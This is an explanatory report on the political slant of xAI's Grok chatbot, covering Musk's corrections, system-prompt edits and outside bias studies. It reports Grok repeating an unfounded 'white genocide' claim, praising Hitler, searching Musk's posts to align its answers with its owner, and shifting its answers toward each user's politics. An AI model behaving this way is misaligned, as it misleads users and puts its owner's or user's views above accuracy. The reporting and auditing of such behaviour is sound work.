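# Grok's political slant: Elon Musk's "anti-woke" corrections and what bias studies find

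## What Grok is, and what "woke" and "neutral" mean in the dispute

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023 as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Musk also owns X, formerly Twitter, where users can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. People can also use it through a website, phone apps and the screens of Tesla cars. It has been free to X users, within limits, since December 2024. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave xAI a $200 million contract.

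Musk founded the company as xAI in March 2023. It absorbed X two years later, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined company in February 2026. The AI business became SpaceXAI that July and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. For simplicity, this report uses "xAI" for all of these.

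### What Musk set out to build

Musk criticized ChatGPT before he had a company to compete with it. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2022 he tweeted that training an AI to be "woke" amounted to lying and would have "deadly" consequences. "Woke" began as Black American slang for being alert to racism. Its opponents now use it for progressive views on race, gender and identity that they consider dogmatic. *Musk issues woke AI warning*, from AM 920 The Answer, quotes Musk's summary of the "woke mind virus", which begins with "very, very divisive identity politics". Critics of ChatGPT could point to users who found that it wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump, on the ground that it gave only neutral answers.

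In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build an alternative to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". He described it as "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the ..." (Fortune, 2023). He said ChatGPT's makers were training it to be "politically correct, which is another way of saying untruthful things" (SFist, 2023). He also made a safety argument, saying that an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it, and that training AI to deceive was a path to dystopia. *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) reported that experts questioned Musk's own neutrality. TruthGPT became Grok, and Musk was still calling the model "maximally truth-seeking" when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

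Few people who work on AI would dispute that training a model to deceive is dangerous. Musk's slogan also equates political correctness with falsehood by definition, which is contested. Some politically correct answers are false or evasive and others are accurate, so each answer has to be checked.

### Where a political lean gets in

A model gets most of its knowledge, and much of its outlook, from the text used in its first and largest training stage. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, said in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) that redoing that stage to change the model's politics would be "fairly expensive". A company can change the model's answers more cheaply through post-training, the system prompt or search.

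*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual steps of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asked for the capital of France, a raw model may continue with another question, about the capital of Germany. The company therefore trains it on pairs of questions and good answers, and as few as 1,000 pairs can be enough to teach it to respond. Next, the model writes between four and nine answers to each of many prompts, and human raters rank them. The company trains a second model to predict these rankings, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well on that model. Political judgments affect the rankings because somebody has to decide what a good answer about abortion looks like, and the raters add their own judgment to whatever rules they get. This training also shapes the chatbot's answers to questions that no rater saw.

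This takes weeks at least. xAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, and released it five weeks after Grok 4.5. Outsiders see very little of the process. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists web pages, X posts, users' conversations with Grok and material that employees and "tutors" create, but only as general categories, without the examples themselves or the instructions to raters. A company can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and the new model may pick up the other's lean along with its skills. Musk said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" done this with models from OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot he had set out to correct.

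The system prompt is a page or so of standing instructions that xAI places in front of every conversation. An employee can edit it without retraining the model, and answers can shift within minutes and shift back just as fast. Fortune (2025) reported that when users complained in July 2025 that Grok had moved to the right, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI traced the change to an edit of the prompt that same week. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a document on the model's testing and safeguards, xAI named instructions in the prompt as its main safeguard against political bias and said that they reduced it sharply.

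The prompt is also the easiest of the three to inspect. xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit to the version on X, Neowin reported. But staff update the public copy by hand. Two months later, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the published history.

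Search is the third way slant can enter Grok's answers. Grok can look up web pages and X posts before it answers, and the answer then takes on some of the slant of what it finds. This material changes from minute to minute without any action by xAI, but xAI can influence the search through instructions about sources. In a July 2025 prompt that Willison quoted, xAI told Grok to look for sources "representing all parties" and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The second instruction discounts newspapers but includes no similar caution about X posts. Users can often see what Grok looked up, which is how they noticed that Grok 4 sometimes checked Musk's opinions before giving its own, as The Decoder described. They cannot see why the search returned those posts rather than others.

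The three routes also make Grok hard to test. Researchers often query it through the API, the interface for developers, which can leave out both the consumer prompt and the search of X, so they may be studying something rather different from what X users see. Even xAI, in the Grok 4 card, gave a political-bias score only for the API version. Timoneda concludes that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour, and that seems right. An overnight change points to the prompt and a lean that persists across many prompts points to training, but beyond that, identifying the cause is mostly inference.

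### Why most chatbots score left of centre

Musk's complaint about rival chatbots has a basis. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) tested several models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. All of them scored as economically left and socially libertarian. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models fell in the same quadrant. Meta has conceded that leading models, including its own, "historically have leaned left", in a passage quoted in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025).

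It is less clear how much this matters outside a questionnaire. Timoneda also cites a 2026 study by Barmettler, who had models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Most of the models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates.

The best-supported explanation is the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large samples from six datasets used to train three models whose training data is public, and had language models classify each document as left, right or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the documents in the pre-training sets were political, and among those there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two post-training sets, which were smaller and less political, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3 to one.

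Ceron and colleagues then used 239 statements from European voting guides to compare the stances in the training data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was already strong before post-training, which suggests that later stages mostly sharpen an existing lean. The result covers only eight issues and fairly small models, and the researchers do not claim that it proves cause. They did not test Grok, since nobody outside xAI can sample its training data. Musk also points to training data, saying that the "woke mind virus" is hard to remove from AI because the internet holds so much woke content.

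Other researchers look for the cause in the people and aims of post-training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that the goals companies train for correlate strongly with left-leaning or liberal principles. If so, raters who faithfully reward those goals will push a model leftward, whatever their own politics. The steep ratios in Ceron and colleagues' post-training sets fit this account, but they come from one family of models and describe the training examples rather than the raters.

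*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the lean strongest in English and suggests another explanation for it. Training text may reflect expert consensus, which is closer to progressive views on some social and political questions. If so, part of the lean is accuracy, which complicates any attempt to correct it. But this can't explain all of the lean, because many items on political questionnaires ask about values, which no expert consensus settles.

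### Four meanings of "neutral"

People in this dispute use "neutral" for at least four different things. The question whether climate change is human-caused and serious separates them.

| Standard | What it requires | An answer on climate change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint position | The answer lies halfway between the positions of the main political camps | Humans cause some of it, and the danger is moderate |
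| Balanced arguments | The answer gives each camp's case equal room and equal respect, and takes no side | Two cases of the same length and warmth, for and against |
| Equal treatment of users | The same question gets the same answer, whoever asks | Any answer at all, provided that Democrats and Republicans both get it |
| Fidelity to the evidence | The answer states what the best evidence supports, as firmly as the evidence allows, whichever camp it pleases | Yes: human activity is the main cause, and the expected harm is serious |

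On climate change, which Timoneda's experiment treats as a settled topic, an answer halfway between the scientific finding and its denial would be factually wrong. It would also move whenever a party changed its platform, even if nothing about the climate had changed. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) object to midpoints more generally because moderate views are also a political position. They argue that declining to answer isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger.

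Balance works better where reasonable people disagree. On climate change, it leads to what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", presenting a weak view as equal to a strong one. Equal treatment of users requires only consistency, so a chatbot that told everyone climate change was a hoax would meet that standard. Fidelity to the evidence gives the most useful answer here, but even calling climate change "serious" takes some judgment about how much weight to give to harm decades away. Whether to tax carbon depends on values as well as facts, so evidence alone cannot settle it.

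xAI's own tests cover parts of this. For Grok 4 it measured "soft bias" with mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model judged whether the two answers differed in tone, from 0 for no bias to 1 for significant bias, and Grok 4 averaged 0.36. That is a test of balance. It has no check on truth, so two equally calm and equally false answers would get a perfect score. The measure is missing from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A relative of it, "Epistemic Bias", turned up in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* with a rate of 20.4 percent, on a scale too different to compare, and was gone again from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) a month later. The Grok 4.20 card does have something close to a test of equal treatment. xAI ran pairs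 of conversations in which the user held opposite beliefs, about UFOs for instance, and the answers differed substantially in 35 percent of the pairs.

xAI has promised both "political neutrality" and a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, as The Decoder noted. The system prompt that it published in May 2025 joined the two in one phrase, "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", according to a Verge report that Techyes carries. If neutral means faithful to the evidence, the promises are one promise. If it means the midpoint, or equal time for both sides, they collide on every question where the evidence favours one camp. An edit that moved Grok's climate answer toward the middle would make it more neutral in the midpoint sense and less true. The same goes for findings that part of the left dislikes, such as the safety of genetically modified food.

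Musk equates "woke" with untruthful, which assumes that honest answers will never look left-wing. This hides the conflict between making Grok accurate and keeping it from sounding left-wing. The conflict rarely arises on pure questions of values, such as whether abortion is wrong, because facts don't settle them. But many political arguments depend on facts, including the argument over which side commits more political violence, where Musk has already disputed Grok's answer.

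## Musk's corrections: what was changed and what it did

Musk has promised to correct Grok's politics more often than xAI has documented doing so. Nearly all the changes outsiders can confirm are edits to the system prompt, made between February and July 2025. Some were made in response to Musk's complaints, and others undid earlier edits that had gone wrong.

| Date | What set it off | Change that outsiders could see |
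|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A test scored Grok as left-libertarian | None |
| February 2025 | Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation | A prompt edit shielding Musk and Trump, soon reversed |
| May 2025 | An "unauthorized" edit about South Africa | xAI restored the old prompt and began publishing its prompts |
| June 2025 | Musk's complaints about an answer on political violence and about Grok's sources | A new prompt in early July |
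| June 2025 | Musk's call for "politically incorrect" facts to train on | None |
| July 2025 | Antisemitic replies on X | xAI removed several prompt lines and later brought one back |
| July 2025 | Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions | New prompt lines; xAI also promised a fix to the model |
| February 2026 | Musk's claim that rival chatbots "equivocate" | A new model, with no stated political change |

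### The first promise

About a month after Grok's release, the research scientist David Rozado gave it the Political Compass questionnaire. It scored as economically left and socially libertarian, close to ChatGPT but slightly further left. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Musk replied to Rozado on X that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", and that he said in a follow-up that the test did not seem accurate. He had some grounds for doubt, since models that lean left on questionnaires can look moderate on other tasks.

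xAI did not publish its prompts at the time, so outsiders could not see what the "immediate action" was, or whether there was any. Rozado went on to give eleven political tests to 24 models. Most of them came out left of centre, and so did Grok, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. He first presented this work in January 2024, only weeks after Musk's promise, and may have tested Grok before any correction could take effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that the promise failed, but there is no evidence that it succeeded.

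### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and saw in its displayed reasoning that its system prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

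This edit told the model which search results to discard. It protected two people rather than a political position, and its effect seems to have ended when the instruction was removed. When Fortune asked Grok the question after the reversal, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation" but was "not the top dog". Al-Sibai's *You Are Being Updated This Week* reports that Grok was still calling him a "top misinformation spreader" in March.

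Early on May 14, somebody edited the prompt again. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. The phrase refers to a supposed campaign to kill white farmers. Musk was promoting this claim at the time, but there is no evidence for it. The Decoder reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt. xAI did not say who had made the change.

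*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Grok's reply to a user who had asked about a baseball pitcher's pay. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated", then noted that South African courts had dismissed it as "imagined". The edit had forced the subject into the answer but did not fully control what Grok said about it.

xAI responded by posting its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised that employees could no longer change them without review. Outsiders now had dated texts to compare, but the record has gaps. Besides the line that Willison could not find in it, there may be instructions that xAI does not publish at all. Researchers who tested Grok 4.7 in October 2026 found that a request through the API carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of words, which they could neither see nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les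 biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) suggests that these could be hidden instructions. If so, even a test "without a prompt" may include one.

### From "legacy media" to "politically incorrect"

In June 2025, around the time of the assassination of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, a user asked Grok which side had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it." When another user asked Grok to check Musk's claim, it gave the same answer. According to ZME Science, it counted 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. Those totals are Grok's own summary of its sources, but several studies support the finding that right-wing attacks killed more people.

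Within about a week Musk complained again, this time about Grok's sources. Grok had cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, and Rolling Stone in criticising Phillip Buchanan, a conservative influencer who posts as Catturd. Musk told Grok that its sourcing was "terrible" and added, "You are being updated this week." The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok* described this as a pledge of "immediate retraining", but Musk promised only an update, which could mean a few new lines in the prompt. This complaint was more reasonable than the one about violence, because Media Matters is partisan and a careful writer would tell readers so before relying on it.

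On June 21 Musk asked X users to post "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually ...", which xAI would use to train Grok. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke was not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI used any of the replies.

The visible change came over the July 4 weekend, when Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The May prompt had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The July prompt added the line about biased media viewpoints and told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon reported more right-leaning answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one that called electing more Democrats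 "detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for remaking the federal government.

Taken literally, the "politically incorrect" instruction only requires the model to follow the evidence. But it mentions only truths that offend progressives. An even-handed version would also have covered claims that conservatives dislike, such as the one about political violence that had annoyed Musk.

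On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers removed parts of the prompt to see what difference each made, and they blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced. These told Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

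Together, these lines could have led the model to match the tone of an extremist post without worrying about giving offence. Whoever wrote them may have wanted livelier and less cautious replies, but the instructions applied to every subject that users raised. xAI did not include the "politically incorrect" line from the July 4 weekend among the three it blamed. Outsiders have only xAI's word for which lines were responsible, since they could not repeat its experiments on the live system.

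Reports conflict on what happened next to the "politically incorrect" line. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI withdrew it after the antisemitic replies, told Grok on July 11 to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and restored the line on July 15. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt, from the time of the apology, that still allowed politically incorrect claims. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says that xAI removed the line in its mid-July fix to Grok 4. The likeliest explanation is that these accounts describe different prompts, because xAI kept several prompt files for different versions of Grok. The prompt in the apology report also told Grok to assume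 bias in the views of X users as well as the media, which was a sensible change.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the antisemitic replies. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, needed only one attempt to reproduce its habit of looking up Musk's opinions. Asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Others saw the same thing with abortion and immigration.

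In tests by the news agency AFP, whose report SpaceDaily carried, Grok left Musk out of most answers. But when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it studied the polls, looked for Musk's posts and found that his recent ones did not mention the race. It still noted that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison thought Grok did so because it had learned in training that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his views as a guide to its own. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a question that began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" produced a longer answer with a range of sources and arguments on both sides.

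xAI's account was close to Willison's. Asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". A model can therefore pick up its owner's politics even if nobody tells it to.

xAI added a line saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another addition, which Willison (2025) found in a separate file, told Grok not to search the web or X when users asked about its own identity or preferences. xAI said that a search for Grok's surname had turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. These lines restrain the habit without removing its cause. The company acknowledged as much when it said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", but it gave no details that would let outsiders check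 whether the fix arrived.

### What the New York Times measured

Individual replies on X cannot show whether Grok's answers shifted overall. In September 2025 the New York Times published a more systematic test, using 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters put the questions to Grok through the API, adding the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, and analysed thousands of answers.

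By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reported that the first update after the antisemitic replies moved answers markedly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. The gap between Grok's economic and social answers widened over the period.

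Some answers changed completely:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which side has been more violent since 2016? | Cannot say "without neutral statistics" (May 16 prompt) | The left, which data associate with "more violent incidents" (July 6 prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (July 8) | Two; the earlier idea is "subjective fluff" (July 11) |
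| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |

The last of these shows most clearly how a complaint from Musk could lead to a new answer. He called the original an "idiotic response", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), and promised to "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025). By the next morning Grok was naming low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite themes. The question has no single correct answer, so the new one can't be called less accurate, but it is hard to see why it was more neutral.

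If the same model gets the same question under two different prompts, any difference in its answers comes from the prompts or from chance, and asking many times reduces the role of chance. Because the Times analysis replayed old prompts in this way, it is much better evidence than screenshots that users choose to share.

However, the replay cannot recreate the posts and web pages that Grok would have found on a particular day in June, or the conversation in which somebody tagged it. It also leaves out any instructions that xAI never published and any retraining between the dates. On the question about political violence, the replayed Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt, but in June the live Grok on X gave a firm answer with figures. If xAI had not changed the prompt in between, the difference must come from something else, and search is the obvious candidate.

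The headline result also measures only the direction of each change, not its size or where the answer ended up. An answer that moves right may still be on the left, or may have started in the centre.

The Times put the same questions to a version that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Without the instructions, Grok relies on its training, which has much in common with that of its rivals and drew partly on OpenAI's models. The comparison shows that the prompt made Grok's answers more partisan, but the answers without it were not necessarily centrist, because those rivals tend to score left of centre on questionnaires.

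The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok comes from deliberate editorial choices. That fits the rightward shift in its answers on government and the economy, but does not explain why so many answers on social questions moved left, contrary to what Musk wanted. One possibility is that Grok, told to distrust the media and think independently, relied more on its training, which leaned left on those subjects. This is a guess that the Times test could not settle. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the newspaper, "It's not that easy to control," and noted that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

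### Selling Grok as "based"

On February 17, 2026, Musk advertised Grok's politics as already correct, writing "Grok 4.20 is BASED" in a post that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* reproduces. "Based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for holding unfashionable views without apology. As evidence, Musk cited Grok's answer of "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land. His screenshots showed ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answering yes, and Gemini calling the matter complex.

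*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes further comparisons of Grok with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Asked whether Trump is racist, Grok answered "No", while the other three declined to give a yes or no. Asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok said that he was, ChatGPT said that he was not, and Gemini and Claude would not choose. An xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence".

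These examples are weak evidence of a correction. People promoting Grok chose them, each appears to show a single reply, and none is compared with a reply from an earlier Grok. xAI did not say what it had changed to produce these answers. Grok 4.20 was a new model, so the cause could be its training, its prompt or both. Outside tests, including a later comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, can provide better evidence of whether the newer models lean differently.

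The promotion also reversed an earlier policy. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok in its prompt that if a "subjective political question" forced a certain format or a partisan response, it could ignore the restriction and give a "non-partisan viewpoint". A yes-or-no question about whether Trump is racist fits that description. Seven months later, Musk promoted one-word answers to such questions as Grok's advantage over its rivals. These answers may appeal to users who are tired of hedging, but they are not neutral in the sense of presenting both sides.

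Grok's answers could still embarrass Musk in November 2026. On November 8, he asked it to check a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and Grok judged the claims "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes and cited posts in which the account's owner had said that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". It added that Musk had replied to the account and shared its posts several times before (Landymore, 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*).

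## Where outside studies place Grok

Studies published in 2026 place Grok slightly to the left, far to the right, or closer to the politics of whichever user is asking. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, call the earlier evidence on Grok mixed because some evaluations grouped it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. The Washington Post counted the arguments in short answers, the research studio Convovo required Grok to name a candidate, and Timoneda varied the user's politics to see whether Grok's answers changed. They also tested different versions of Grok, all through the API rather than on X.

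### Which side's arguments Grok gives

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind several chatbots and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the results, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives three of the model versions.

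| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya, from the right-wing network Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Grok model was probably 4.3, the newest that xAI had made generally available when Timoneda chose systems to test a week later. It gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still slightly outnumbered them. The questions came from a study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. Stanford's business school says there were 30, which fits all the percentages in the table. If that total is right, Grok gave 12 purely left-leaning answers and 10 purely right-leaning ones, and changing one answer from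 left to right would have produced a tie.

Musk replied that Grok is balanced, and Mediaite also ranked it with Gemini as "by far the most balanced". The 12 to 10 split is close to even across the whole set of questions. But nearly three-quarters of Grok's answers gave only one side, so someone who asked just one of the questions would probably get a one-sided answer. Claude's one-sided answers all leaned left, but it presented both sides about twice as often as Grok did.

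The main weakness of the test is the 30-word limit, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the results. The results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the Post asked each question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable. The scoring also rewards answers for presenting two sides, regardless of the merits of either side. Gemini, the only model to argue for conquest, got credit for giving arguments both for and against using the US military to conquer territory for its resources.

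The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers had used human readers instead. More than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models, and on 18 of the 30 questions they saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the answers, according to Stanford GSB. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok was deemed the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Readers' impressions of longer answers and a reporter's count of arguments in 30-word ones are too different to compare directly, so the Post's result doesn't prove that Grok has since moved right.

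Vetto, a commercial evaluator, tested how well five models stay neutral under pressure from opinionated users. Grok 4.3 ranked first with a pass rate of 72 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 57 percent, but AI judges did the scoring and one of them was a Grok model.

Grok looks less neutral in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia it writes, which xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues had four AI models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. The models judged 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles biased, against 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right and more critical of social liberals. Even Grok, which was one of the judges, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. But the judges disagreed widely about what counts as bias. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of all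 the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25 percent neutral.

### Making Grok pick a candidate

Convovo, led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published "Ask a Model to Take a Side" on October 21, 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each of 479 races for Congress or governor. In this forced-choice test, they told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Both models could search the web, and each got every question three times.

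The headline result was that Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT the Democrat 97 percent. Those percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, took the counts from Convovo's public data, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Republican | 952 | 29 |
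| Chose the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Chose another candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok made 952 Republican choices, which is 92 percent of its 1,038 choices between the two main parties but only 66 percent of all its answers. The equivalent figure for GPT falls from 97 to 75 percent when all answers are counted. The partisan split is still very large, but Grok refused about a quarter of the time even when told to choose.

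Grok and GPT often chose against a district's partisan lean. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, while GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. The one exception Parikh found was that Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as sexual harassment claims.

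The two models also used different sources. Grok's search results included posts or pages from X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Grok's searches also returned nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT tended to look up healthcare and abortion.

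Convovo then switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In an earlier trial of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's comes from its searches.

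That is plausible for GPT. The test shows that Grok recommends Republicans only when it has search results, but not why it searches for what it does. Its search terms could come from its training or from instructions, including any in the roughly 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could not see. The follow-up also changed both the access to search and the information about candidates, so it cannot isolate the effect of search.

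Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models an open question about each of the 35 Senate races, without requiring them to name a candidate, every day for the 18 days before the election. Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. This doesn't contradict Convovo's findings, since a model can use both the Times and an activist voter guide for the same answer. But it does suggest that telling Grok to choose a candidate affected what it searched for.

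OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps of both companies refused the same question. This is a good objection to any claim that Grok was telling X users to vote Republican, but a less persuasive defence of the models, because other companies build products on them through the API. Parikh also later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the consumer apps, and the recommendations mostly matched the study's results. xAI did not respond in time for the press report.

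### Different answers for different users

Timoneda tested whether Grok treats people with different politics equally. The experiment, published in September 2026, covered 7,500 conversations with six systems, including Grok 4.3. Timoneda registered the plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

In each conversation, a scripted user chatted for seven turns and revealed a randomly assigned view, such as strong opposition to abortion. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without choosing counted as a refusal.

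Grok refused to take a position on abortion 85 percent of the time. When it did take one, its answers averaged 0.07 with strongly conservative users, close to a total ban, and 4.05 with strongly liberal users, still slightly restrictive. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and averaged 4.82 with strong conservatives and 8.40 with strong liberals. Both systems shifted toward the views the user had revealed, but GPT-5.5 moved between the centre and the liberal end of the scale, and Grok between the centre and the conservative end.

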